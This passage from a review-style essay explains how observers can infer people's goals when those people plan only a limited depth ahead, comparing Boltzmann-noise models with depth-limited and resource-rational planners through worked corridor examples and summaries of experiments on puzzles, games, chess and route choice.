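where P₀(a) is the default probability of action a and P(a) is the probability with which the person actually chooses it. The best policy at this price is

P(a) ∝ P₀(a) × exp(Q(a) / α)

If the default treats all actions equally, this is the Boltzmann model with a sensitivity of 1/α. Otherwise, it can predict that a person will usually choose the option they value less, which the plain Boltzmann model cannot. Suppose the person in the corridor knows that the left exit is worth 5 and the right exit 10, but has a habit of going left nine times in ten. If we treat each trip as a single choice and set α = 5, the ratio of left to right turns is 9 × exp(−1), or about 3.3, so the person goes left 77% of the time despite preferring the right exit. If both exits were worth ten times as much, the person would almost always go right.

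Jarrett and colleagues also penalize the planner for using a picture of the world that differs from what the evidence supports, which allows for optimism and pessimism, and for changing its beliefs in response to new observations. They begin with a cap on each kind of information processing and convert the caps into penalties. Caps and penalties are mathematically related, but they imply different behavior when the stakes rise. Someone with a fixed cap does no more processing, while someone who faces a fixed penalty per unit of processing may do a lot more.

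Jarrett and colleagues also reverse the usual inference. They specify what the person ought to want and infer the limits that would explain why the person falls short of it.

They illustrate the difference with two simulated doctors who pay for tests before deciding whether a patient is ill. One reads too much into each positive result, while the other reads the results correctly but needs less evidence before deciding. Both tend to diagnose an illness after two positive tests, when they should wait for three. In the true reward function, a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times as bad as a right one is good. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning gives ratios of about 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, so it makes both look less worried about mistakes than they are and can't tell them apart. The new method can tell them apart when the reward is fixed at its true value.

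This is useful for auditing decisions when everyone agrees on the goal, but less useful when the observer is trying to infer the goal. Jarrett and colleagues call their results an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and do not claim to describe how a clinician actually thinks.

A further drawback of the basic version for questions about planning horizons is that it penalizes departing from a habit, regardless of how long it takes to discover that the departure is worthwhile. Two equally unusual routes receive the same penalty even if one is obvious and the other takes an hour to find. *People Do Not Just Plan, They Plan to Plan* applies information costs to planning itself and uses them to predict how long people take to respond.

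### A cost for every mistake

The most common complaint about resource-rational models is that they can make any behaviour look rational if the observer is free to choose the cost of thinking. If the person in the corridor does not check even when both exits are worth ten times as much, the observer can explain this by raising the total cost of checking from 3 to above 20. If the person checks when the stakes are low but not when they are high, the observer can say that thinking about big decisions costs more because they are stressful.

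One reply is that rationality is a working assumption, not a conclusion. In their response to commentaries on their article, Lieder and Griffiths describe resource-rational analysis as a methodological advance that helps researchers understand how people think, why they differ and how they could do better. A psychologist can accept this and judge each model by its predictions, but an observer who wants to know someone's preferences needs more than good predictions.

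A stronger reply is to fix the cost function in advance, or at least to use the same one across many tasks. Suppose checking costs the same in both corridors. A person who checks when the stakes are low must then have a total cost below 2, and one who doesn't check when the stakes are high must have a total cost above 20. No single cost meets both conditions, so a person who did both would refute the model.

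How well this works in practice depends on whether the inferred costs stay the same from task to task, and Felso's results are not encouraging. On a scale from 0 to 10, the inferred cost of inspecting a place before any place that follows it averaged 4.3 among people whose largest rewards lay at the end of the web and 1.2 among people whose largest rewards lay at the beginning. If these numbers measured a lasting feature of people's minds, the two groups should have had similar averages. In a separate study of 710 people, the inferred costs did not predict how much people said they plan or think about the future.

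It is also hard to tell which costs a person has. The version with all five costs fit best when Felso used one model for everyone, but it was the best fit for almost nobody when each person could have a different model. The largest group, about 23 of the 122 participants, was best described by a model whose only cost was moving the mouse. Outer places were further away on the screen as well as further in the future, so someone who disliked moving the mouse could look like someone who disliked thinking ahead.

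Felso calls the inference problem "ill posed" because many different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, and suggests rearranging the web so that screen distance and depth are no longer correlated. For now, the evidence supports using the method to separate people with high and low depth costs, with a fair number of mistakes, but not treating the five weights as a person's true costs.

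### The cost of deciding how to think

A second objection is that deciding how best to think can be harder than the original task. In a web with twelve hidden amounts and six routes, comparing the routes is easy once the amounts are known. But each amount is either still hidden or revealed to be one of four numbers, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible states of knowledge. An optimal planner needs to know what to do in each state it might reach. If that is too much work, the planner would have to decide how much effort to spend on deciding how to think, and so on without end.

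Defenders can answer that people don't have to solve the meta-level problem while planning. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* defines a resource-rational process as the best strategy that a particular kind of mind could carry out. Evolution or practice may have supplied the strategy, which can be easy to follow even if it was hard to find. The rule "Look at the outer places first and stop when one is good", for example, takes almost no effort to apply. This answer works best for familiar tasks. Felso analysed only the last 20 of each participant's 40 rounds, because the model assumes that people already know which amounts are possible.

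The other answer is that people use shortcuts to decide what to think about, such as the myopic value of computation. Felso cites research in which this shortcut explained behaviour in the original, one-off Mouselab task almost as well as the full resource-rational model. The shortcut and the full model can differ more in tasks with several steps, as they did in the corridor, where the three small computations were useful only together.

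The observer has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they have to solve the meta-level problem again for every combination of costs they consider. An earlier version of Felso's method solved it exactly, which was so slow that the work was limited to small webs. The shortcut makes larger webs feasible.

But the observer has to guess which shortcut the person uses, and a wrong guess distorts the inferred cost. Suppose each computation in the corridor costs the person 0.5, and they fail to check only because they judge computations one at a time. An observer who assumes they think optimally will conclude that checking costs more than the 2 it would gain, or at least 0.67 per computation. The observer will overestimate how much the person dislikes thinking and miss that they decide poorly when to think.

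## Which human errors these models predict

The Boltzmann model and every model of limited planning predict mistakes. To find out whether people's foresight or thinking is limited, researchers need tasks in which the models predict mistakes in different places.

### Errors that follow the difficulty of the search

If people's errors were only Boltzmann noise, people would do equally well on two puzzles with the same rewards, the same number of moves and equally harmful mistakes, even if one puzzle took far more thought.

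A fair test of these models holds the length of the task roughly constant and changes how far ahead a person must look, because people can do worse on longer tasks even when their errors have nothing to do with planning. Someone who makes such an error on 5% of moves completes two moves without error 90% of the time, but eight moves only 66% of the time.

Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*. Participants had 60 seconds per puzzle to trace a path through a grid on their phones, collecting every gem without passing through the same point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, but in others this leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan a route through as many as eight gems at once. The puzzles came in three sizes, and each size included puzzles at three levels of required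 planning depth: one gem, two to four, and five or more.

The analysis covers the 65 people who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles. They were less likely to solve puzzles that required more foresight, even among puzzles of the same size. On the smallest grids, the fitted regression implies that each step up through the three foresight classes lowers the odds of success by about 60%. Failures were still rare, partly because players could backtrack. According to the same regression, a typical participant would solve almost all of the easiest puzzles and about 96% of the hardest.

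Eluchans and colleagues also fitted planners that sometimes move at random. The randomness needed to match people's behaviour rose with the depth the puzzle required (a correlation of 0.6). An observer who explained all errors as noise would therefore need different noise levels for the same person on different puzzles, and the noise model offers no way to predict those levels.

This argument has a gap, because puzzles that require more foresight may also have more points where a wrong move makes them unsolvable. If so, even a perfect planner who slipped at random would fail at them more often. Errors that no amount of random noise could produce are better evidence of limited foresight.

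### Losses that cut a plan short

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, looked for one such error. They taught 46 people a map of six places, each with two buttons that led to two other places. Participants won or lost a fixed sum on every move and had to earn as much as they could in a given number of moves, from two to eight. On half the rounds they entered the last few moves in one go, so they could not see the result of one before choosing the next.

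Ordinary moves were worth 140, 20 or −20 pence. A few moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. Some of these losses led to a gain of 140 pence, which a person who pruned every plan at a large loss would never see. Pruning this way cost the 140-pence group nothing, because an equally good plan always avoided the large loss, but it cost the other two groups money.

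Huys and colleagues began with a model that searches every plan to the end and then chooses with Boltzmann noise. It gave the higher value to the action people actually took 77% of the time. They then let the search stop early, with a leaf value of zero:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − p) × (the Q-value of the best action in the next state)

where p is the probability of stopping after that move. A version with one p for large losses and another for all other moves fitted better than a version with a single p, after a penalty for the extra parameter. In the best-fitting model, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. If p is 0.5 after a large loss, for example, a path that loses 70 and then gains 140 counts as −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0, although it is really worth 70.

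A strong dislike of losing can look like a failure to look past a loss. If a path loses 100 and then gains 140, someone who stops at the loss values it at −100. Someone who considers both moves but feels the loss as if it were 240 also values it at −100. When the loss comes on the last move, the first person values that move at −100 and the second at −240. An observer needs to tell the two apart because a dislike of losses is arguably part of what a person wants, while a failure to look past a loss is not.

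Huys and colleagues let the weight of each gain and loss vary, and found that people weighted the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains of the same size. Early stopping after losses still improved the fit, but adding these weights to the best model did not.

Participants also responded differently to the same loss depending on where it came in a plan. With three moves to make, people in the 70-pence group were willing to take the loss to collect the larger gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move plan, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. Huys and colleagues show that constant stopping probabilities can sometimes produce this kind of pattern, because their effects build up along a plan.

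The results give less support to the idea that people prune wherever pruning is worthwhile. A resource-rational planner would prune less when pruning forfeits more money. But letting the stopping probability differ among the three groups did not improve the model, so people seem to have pruned about as much when it was expensive as when it was free. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex.

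Limited search can't explain another error they found, because people made it on their last move, which requires no looking ahead. From one of the six places, a move that lost 20 led to a place where the next move could win 140. With at least two moves left, people correctly made the losing move about 90% of the time. With one move left, they still made it about 40% of the time, although they could no longer go on to win the 140 and the other button would have won them 20.

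To account for this, Huys and colleagues added an attraction to places that had tended to lead to rewards in the past, and the resulting model matched 91% of choices. Some of the improvement over 77% comes from limits on planning and some from this attraction, which has little to do with planning. A model that only repeated previously rewarded choices fitted much worse than the models that searched, so habit alone could not explain the choices.

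### Planning against the clock

Another way to make planning harder without changing the rewards is to give people less time. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) gave 15 people two seconds for each choice and another 15 people 0.7 seconds.

On each trial, participants chose between two pictures, moved to one of two middle places, chose between two more pictures and arrived at one of four end points. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time and to a rarer one the other 30%. One end point held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved to another.

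People's choices after a rewarded trial depend on how far ahead they plan. Someone who plans both choices works out how best to return to the rewarded end point. Someone who plans only one choice ahead works out how to return to the middle place they came through, because they remember that it led to a reward. Someone who doesn't plan chooses the same picture again. The table shows each person's first choice on the next trial.

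| Moves on the rewarded trial | Plans both choices | Plans one choice, then uses learned values | Uses learned values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | repeats | repeats | repeats |
| Usual, then rare | switches | repeats | repeats |
| Rare, then usual | switches | switches | repeats |
| Rare, then rare | repeats | switches | repeats |

In the second row, a rare move carried the person to an end point that is easier to reach from the other middle place. The full planner therefore switches pictures, while the one-step planner goes back to the middle place that seemed to lead to the reward. Random noise would bring every entry in the table closer to an even chance, but it could not turn the full-planning column into the one-step column. This task can therefore distinguish a person who plans less from one who chooses more carelessly.

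Both groups showed signs of full planning, but these were weaker in the hurried group. The one-step pattern was stronger in the hurried group after rewarded trials but not after unrewarded ones. With 15 people in each group, neither comparison is very secure on its own. Keramati and colleagues also fitted every combination of the three strategies. For the first choice, the best combination in both groups mixed full planning with one-step planning and left out the strategy that relies only on learned values. One-step planning had significantly more weight in the hurried group.

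The experiment also shows that a model with a leaf value of zero can predict human choices badly. The only reward comes at the end, so a one-step planner with that leaf value would assign the same value to the first two pictures. The hurried participants did have preferences between them, which followed what they had learned about the middle places.

Huys and colleagues tried the same repair in their own task, replacing zero with learned values wherever the search stopped, but it did not improve the model. One likely reason is that their participants won or lost money on every move and the number of moves varied each time, so a place's average past payoff was a poor guide to what it could still yield. An observer therefore can't assume that a leaf value that works well in one task will suit another.

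### What practice changes

If short horizons cause errors, people who get better at a game should be looking further ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues tested this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, each trying to get four in a row. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search completely.

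The model is a best-first search that scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and prunes continuations that score badly. Besides limited search, its errors come from random noise in the scores and a chance of overlooking any given pattern.

In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves that van Opheusden and colleagues had held back from fitting. A random guess on an empty board would be right one time in 36. The researchers compared the model with 22 alternatives and concluded that a good account needs the pattern scores, the search and the overlooked patterns. When another 40 people chose between two moves or judged a position, the model also predicted their answers better than one that played perfectly and broke ties at random.

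Other evidence suggests that people search in a similar way to the model. The size of the model's search predicted how long players took to move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment that tracked the eyes of ten players, the squares covered by the model's search tended to be the ones players looked at (a correlation of 0.54). A model of noisy optimal choice would not predict response times or eye movements.

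Thirty people then played against computers over five sessions. Their strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which is enough to turn an even match into an expected score of about 63%. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The quality of the pattern scores fell slightly, at a cost of about 7 points. (The three figures are separate estimates and don't add up exactly to 90.)

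Better players planned further ahead, but attention contributed at least as much to their improvement. An observer whose model allowed players to differ only in planning depth would have to conclude that a player who overlooks an obvious threat can't see two moves ahead.

Results from 1,000 users of a phone version of the game were similar, except that the phone users also became better at judging positions, perhaps because they started out worse at it than the laboratory volunteers. In *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues used the same game with people aged 8 to 25 and again separated three components of planning, which develop along different paths.

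Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested time limits, giving another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated planning depth increased with the time available, as Keramati and colleagues' results would suggest, but the players did not play better. With 20 seconds, they overlooked more patterns, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra search.

### When people stop thinking

A resource-rational model also predicts when a person will decide they have thought enough. The Mouselab task, in which amounts are hidden on a spider's web, is well suited to testing this prediction.

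Ninety-five people played a version in which each click brought a three-second wait and every place in the web was equally likely to hold −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. The best strategy is to stop clicking once the best route is well ahead of the runner-up or, to a lesser extent, once it is good enough on its own. People were more likely to stop in both cases, but the lead over the runner-up affected their decisions only about a third as strongly as it affected the optimal planner's. As a result, they sometimes stopped before one route was clearly ahead and sometimes kept clicking after one was.

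This did not lower their scores much. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per round than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than they would have earned by clicking at random.

The resource-rational model predicted the group's clicks better than 48 models built from simpler rules for searching and stopping. The result was much closer for individuals, with the resource-rational model best for 45 people and some version of best-first search best for 41. Best-first search is nearly optimal in this web, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart there. The myopic value of computation, a shortcut that values each computation as if it were the last, did much worse than either.

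Varying where the largest amounts lie distinguishes the explanations better. In another experiment, 291 people could click anywhere in the web. When the largest amounts lay at the outer edge, people tended to look there first and work backwards, as the resource-rational model predicts, but they began near the start when the largest amounts were there.

When all places had the same range of amounts, people searched outwards from the start more than they needed to. They opened a place after the one leading to it 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the optimal planner. Thinking about a route in the order of travel may be easier, and an observer could include the extra effort of searching in a different order. Adding this effort to the model improved the predictions considerably.

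These results probably show people at their best. Unlike people deciding about a pension, players didn't have to remember the amounts they had revealed, because the web kept them on the screen, and they had many rounds of practice with immediate feedback.

The evidence on stakes is less consistent. In some experiments people planned more when the rewards were larger, but only in tasks where planning increased their earnings. Eluchans and colleagues doubled the points for half of their puzzles and found that the depth of people's plans depended on the puzzle in the same way in both halves. The participants who pruned after large losses did not prune less when pruning reduced their earnings more. So an observer can't yet assume that someone who makes a mistake when little is at stake would have thought harder about a bigger decision.

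### One person, several depths

The simplest way to build an observer's model is to give each person a single planning depth and estimate it from their behaviour. Eluchans and colleagues tested this assumption by building eight planners, each of which finds the shortest route through the next n gems, with n from one to eight. They compared the number of gems each planner collected with the number people collected before they first turned back.

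In each group of puzzles, the planner with just enough depth to solve them matched people most often. Across all 90 puzzles, a planner that used the minimum depth needed to solve each one described people better than any planner with a fixed depth.

This result follows partly from the design, because a planner that is too shallow for a puzzle can never solve it. The shallow planners were therefore bound to do badly on puzzles that people solved. A more serious alternative explanation is that people always plan deeply and sometimes make mistakes. When Eluchans and colleagues added random moves to all the planners, the adaptive planner still beat fixed depths of one to seven, but they could no longer distinguish it from a fixed depth of eight. The study is therefore strong evidence against a short fixed horizon but weaker evidence against a long one.

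It also does not explain how people could know the right depth before solving the puzzle. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that people might judge it from the general look of the grid, or might start with a shallow plan and extend it until it works. In the second case, depth would be a result of the search rather than fixed beforehand, and an observer would do better to model when the person stops than to estimate how far they look.

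Other experiments also suggest that people don't always plan to the same depth. Keramati and colleagues needed a mixture of two depths to describe choices at the same point in the same task. The people who clicked on the outer edge of the web first were considering distant rewards before near ones, which a planner with a short cut-off would never do. Kim and colleagues' 2026 model, which lets depth vary with the situation, predicted behaviour in two road tasks better than a standard infinite-horizon model, although that comparison alone does not rule out a single finite depth. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* cites 2025 research in which people's strategic reasoning also varied with the environment.

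Even when a model returns a single estimate of planning depth, that estimate depends on assumptions about the search. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model fits players best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players tend to report. The estimates are lower if the model stops once further search is unlikely to change its move, and players' choices don't reveal how unlikely a change must be before they stop. Depth increased with practice under every stopping threshold van Opheusden and colleagues tried, so the evidence that experienced players look further ahead is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of moves.

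## Fitting the reward and the planning limit together

People plan to different depths, and the same person may plan further on one occasion than on another. An observer therefore has to estimate a person's planning limit and reward function together from the person's choices. This takes four steps.

The observer first chooses a family of planners, such as depth-limited planners with a leaf value of zero. This choice determines how a person with a given reward function and depth would behave.

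Next comes a formula for the probability of each action. Nobody can see how far the person looked ahead before acting, so the formula adds up the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ p(h) × πₕ(a | s, R)

The sum runs over every depth h that the observer considers. p(h) is the probability that the person plans to depth h, and πₕ(a | s, R) is the probability that a planner of that depth with reward function R takes action a in state s. πₕ includes any Boltzmann noise or random slips.

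The observer then searches for the combination of reward function and depth probabilities that makes the observed actions most probable. A Bayesian observer instead keeps every combination and gives more weight to those that predicted the actions well. Finally, either observer uses the fitted model to predict behaviour left out of the fitting.

In the corridor, suppose the observer knows that the left exit is worth 5 and the right exit 10, and that the person ends up at the wrong exit by accident on one trip in ten. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead goes left on 90% of trips, and someone who looks at least five steps ahead goes left on 10%. If the person goes left on 70% of trips, the probability q that they look at least five steps ahead must satisfy

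0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.7

so q is 0.25. They plan far enough on one trip in four.

This calculation assumes that a person's depth can change from trip to trip. If each person keeps one depth, the observer should multiply the probabilities of their trips within each depth before adding across depths. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be short-sighted or far-sighted. The probability that they go left twice in a row is 0.25 if their depth is drawn at random for each trip, and 0.41 if it stays the same.

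The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the value of the right exit. An observer who didn't could explain the same 70% without any planning limit, because the Boltzmann model with β = 1 fits those choices if the right exit is worth about 4.2. Different combinations of reward and planning depth can produce the same choices, so a wrong assumption about either one distorts the estimate of the other.

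### Moving the far exit

In the original corridor, the person goes left nine times in ten. In the short-horizon explanation, the right exit is worth 10, but the person looks only three steps ahead and slips on 10% of trips. In the low-value explanation, the right exit is worth 2.8, and the person plans all the way to both exits but chooses with Boltzmann noise. Both explanations predict the same choices, so observing a thousand more trips would not change their relative odds.

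Now suppose somebody moves the right exit so that it is only three steps from the start.

| Explanation | Goes right when the exit is five steps away | Goes right when it is three steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10, horizon of 3 | 10% | 90% |
| Worth 2.8, full planning | 10% | 10% |

The short-sighted person can now see both exits and heads for the 10 unless they slip. The full planner already knew about the right exit and doesn't mind walking, so the move makes no difference to them. A right turn on the first trip has a probability of 0.9 under the short-horizon explanation and 0.1 under the low-value explanation, so it favours the short horizon by 9 to 1. A second right turn would raise the odds to 81 to 1, while a left turn on the first trip would favour the low value by 9 to 1.

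An assistant who started with even odds would now estimate the right exit's worth at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2.8, or about 9.3. The assistant already had reason to choose the right exit before the move, when its expected worth was 6.4, compared with 5 for the left exit. The right exit is the better choice whenever the short-horizon explanation has a probability above about 31%. Allowing for a planning limit can therefore change what an observer should do, even when the behaviour can't confirm that limit.

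The trip doesn't show that the right exit is worth 10, though. That figure came from the explanation. With a constant slip rate, a right exit worth 6 would produce the same 90% of right turns. An observer who assumed Boltzmann noise in the new corridor would estimate 5 + ln 9, or about 7.2. To find the true value, the observer could raise the worth of the left exit until the person switched to it. The trip also can't rule out explanations the observer never considered. For example, someone who sees both exits but has a discount factor of 0.7 would turn right in the new corridor too.

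The example also shows that an observer must test the model in a different layout to tell the two explanations apart. If the observer fits the model to 900 trips in the original corridor and holds back another 100 trips there for testing, both explanations pass.

### Estimating a budget from a search that can stop at any time

Jacob and colleagues call their version of this procedure a latent inference budget model, "latent" because the observer never sees the budget. Everyone in the data shares one reward function, but each person or group has its own distribution of budgets, and the model draws a new budget from that distribution for every action. Fitting the model means finding the reward function and all the budget distributions together.

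The sum over budgets needs the planner's output for every budget, and the observer has to recompute these outputs whenever the estimated reward changes. Running the planner separately for each budget from 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds of search. Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, so a single run of 20 rounds covers all 20 budgets.

The first test of the method used mazes with five exits. Five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the observer had to infer the exits' values and how far ahead each agent searched. In situations not used for fitting, the fitted model correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps ahead.

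Jacob and colleagues ran this test under ideal conditions, because they generated the data with the same kind of planner that they then fitted. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline. The agents could move in four directions, so a random guess would be right about 25% of the time if all four were open. The Boltzmann model scored 20%, which suggests that its fitted values for the exits were badly wrong.

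The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model estimated about the same noise level for all five agents. Jacob and colleagues infer that the remaining prediction errors came from the estimated rewards. This is discouraging for preference inference, which aims to learn the rewards.

The next experiment used data from people playing a language game. A speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. The speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a better example of purple. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will understand a description. The data cover 948 games and almost 47,000 descriptions.

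The budgets did not improve predictions of the colour the speaker meant. With separate budgets for players of different skill, the model was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. With separate budgets for easy, medium and hard rounds, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7% compared with 83.5%. A model with no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3%, so the other models had little room to improve.

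The estimated budgets were more informative than the predictions. The model needed extra rounds of reasoning only for the hardest colours. In the model, the least successful players were purely literal speakers, and the more successful ones were a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who think about the listener.

Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million human chess moves to judge positions and suggest likely moves, then used another 75,000 moves to estimate how long players searched. Their model, with a separate distribution of search budgets for each level of player strength, predicted 44.17% of moves. The best alternative, which kept the search length fixed and varied how strongly the search relied on the network's suggestions, predicted 43.77%. Most of the improvement came from including any search. The network alone predicted 42.06%, and adding the same fixed amount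 of search for every player raised this to 43.64%.

The estimated budgets were again plausible, with larger budgets for stronger players and for those who faced stronger opponents or had more time. This supports interpreting the budget as something like effort. But everyone in a chess game wants to win, so the chess study did not require inferring what people wanted. Of the three tests, only the maze involved unknown preferences, and its players were simulated.

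### Inferring a goal from a plan that fails

A person who makes a serious planning mistake may never reach what they wanted, like the player who wasted a key and could no longer get to the blue gem. A perfect planner who wanted the blue gem would not waste the key, so an observer who assumes perfect planning must conclude that the player wants something else. But if limited search produces these moves one time in five when the player wants the blue gem, and one time in a hundred when the player wants a yellow gem, the moves favour the blue gem by 20 to 1.

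Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which uses their best-first planner with its random search budget and partial plans.

The observer starts with a list of possible goals and creates several hypotheses for each one. Each hypothesis pairs the goal with a partial plan that the planner found for it. Whenever the player moves, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move and less to the others. If the player has made more moves than a hypothesis's plan covers, the observer runs the planner again to extend the plan. The probability of a goal is its hypotheses' share of the total weight.

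When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the observer can copy them and drop the rest. This could discard the right hypothesis, so the observer can also bring back a goal close to the player's current position, or make a new plan from the point where an old one stopped matching the player's moves.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search needs much less computation than ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which needs a complete solution for every possible goal before it can judge a single move. In the gem game, which has about 100,000 states, the ordinary method took an average of 154 seconds per move and still didn't find usable solutions, while Sequential Inverse Plan Search took 0.86 seconds.

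A quarter of the way through each game, the method that models the player's search ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, and the figure was still 74% at the three-quarter point. Guessing among the three gems would give 33%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the Boltzmann method an unfair advantage by letting it see in advance which states the player would visit. It then scored 44% at the early point and 80% at the late one. Modelling the search therefore identified the goal earlier and with less computation, but it was no more accurate late in the game.

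The simulated players who made mistakes in these tests used the same planner as the observer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested players who planned differently. Three quarters of the way through a game where players stack lettered blocks to spell a word, the observer ranked the right word first 87% of the time when its planner matched the players'. This fell to 43% when the players judged their progress with a cruder rule than the observer assumed. A wrong assumption about the rule of thumb guiding a person's search can therefore do as much harm as a wrong assumption about how long they search.

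Five real people also played both games, 30 times each. The method identified the right goal 79% of the time with gems and 73% with words. This is encouraging, although five players is a very small sample.

#### Comparison with human observers

People are good at working out what someone was trying to do, even when the attempt fails, so their judgements are another standard for evaluating such a model. In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten games, six of which contained detours or failures. The participants' judgements about the player's goal correlated at 0.89 with the inferences from Sequential Inverse Plan Search and at 0.51 with those from the Boltzmann method.

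One game shows where the difference comes from. A player picked up a key, then turned back to fetch another that only the blue gem required. The human observers then judged blue the more likely goal, but the Boltzmann method still gave yellow the higher probability. Under Boltzmann noise, a player may well undo their last few moves by accident, so turning back is only weak evidence of their goal.

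Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, followed this up with larger groups of people and two more kinds of mistake. Their simulated players could carry out an action they hadn't planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, or briefly confuse their goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". The model's judgements correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people in the gem game and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the word game.

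The researchers then removed one kind of mistake from the model at a time. In the gem game, removing either planning mistakes or accidental actions made the model do much worse on games that contained that kind of mistake. When a player used up a key and could no longer reach the red gem, people recognized red as the goal as soon as the door opened. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards yellow instead, because yellow was the only gem the player could still reach without a key.

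In the word game, by contrast, the Boltzmann model agreed well with people even when players planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that random noise explained these mistakes well enough because players could undo them in one or two moves. An observer may therefore not need a planning model when mistakes are easy to reverse. However, the noise level did not carry over between the games, as the best-fitting sensitivity was 0.125 for gems and 2 for words.

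These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about other people's goals too. The researchers also designed the games so that particular mistakes would stand out.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search has two other limits for inferring preferences. It keeps the planner's settings fixed, so it doesn't infer that a particular person tends to give up early. It also chooses from a short list of goals, at most 20 in any test, and doesn't estimate how much someone values one thing relative to another.

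The more recent *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) relaxes the need for a list. It gives a vision-language model one to three demonstrations of a household task, and the model writes short programs that might describe the demonstrator's intention, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if that program were right, and the model uses the scores to write better ones. The success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than that of a robot that used a vision-language model without this scoring. The method returns to Boltzmann-style noise, applied both to the choice of plan and to the movements that carry it out. It handles a far larger range of intentions, but it doesn't estimate how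 far the demonstrator looked ahead.

### A horizon that saves the observer work

Some methods use a short planning horizon because full planning would take the observer's computer too long, not as a model of how people plan.

*Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) introduced receding-horizon inverse reinforcement learning. The observer picks a horizon, assumes a leaf value of zero, and looks for a reward function that makes a planner with that horizon behave like the demonstrator. With a horizon of zero, the method learns only which actions the demonstrator prefers in each state, so it amounts to imitation. With a very long horizon, it becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

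If the demonstrator plans far ahead but the observer's model assumes a short horizon, the fitted reward has to make up for the difference. Suppose a far-sighted person in the corridor walks to the right-hand exit, and the observer uses a horizon of 1. The person's first step leads only to another stretch of corridor, so a planner who looks one step ahead has no reason to take it unless that stretch is itself rewarding. To explain the whole walk, the observer has to give each position a higher reward than the one before, and so infers that the person enjoys walking to the right.

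MacGlashan and Littman observed this effect on a 30-by-30 grid. The demonstrator wanted to reach a blue cell worth 1 and avoid cells worth −10. With a horizon of 6, the fitted reward sloped smoothly upwards towards the blue cell instead of showing these isolated gains and losses. It resembled the true value function, which includes everything the demonstrator can expect to gain later.

A reward of this kind can still be useful for choosing actions. After four demonstrations, the researchers tested each method from two new starting points and with the blue cell in a new place. With a horizon of 45, the learner reached the goal every time without hitting an obstacle, after 8 seconds of training. With a horizon of 6, it hit one or two obstacles per test but needed only 1.7 seconds of training. A decision tree that imitated the demonstrator trained in 0.3 seconds and never found the goal in its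 new place. The short-horizon learner could find it because its reward depended on the distance to the nearest blue cell as well as on fixed positions.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applies a related method to real travellers, fitting rewards to 110 million trips on a road network with about 200 million states. Inside the horizon, the method covers every possible path and allows for random choices, which takes a lot of computation. Beyond the horizon, it assumes that the traveller follows the best remaining route, which a standard algorithm can find quickly.

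The leaf value is therefore the exact value of the best route from that point on. A modelled driver with a horizon of 10 knows the best way to a destination 500 turns away, unlike the person in the corridor, who can't see an exit five steps off. The horizon limits only how far ahead the model allows for choices that depart from the best route.

A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes, and the model trained 70% faster than with the classic infinite-horizon method. The researchers suggest the routes may be more accurate because people consider all the nearby paths and approximate the rest, but they did not test this idea on travellers.

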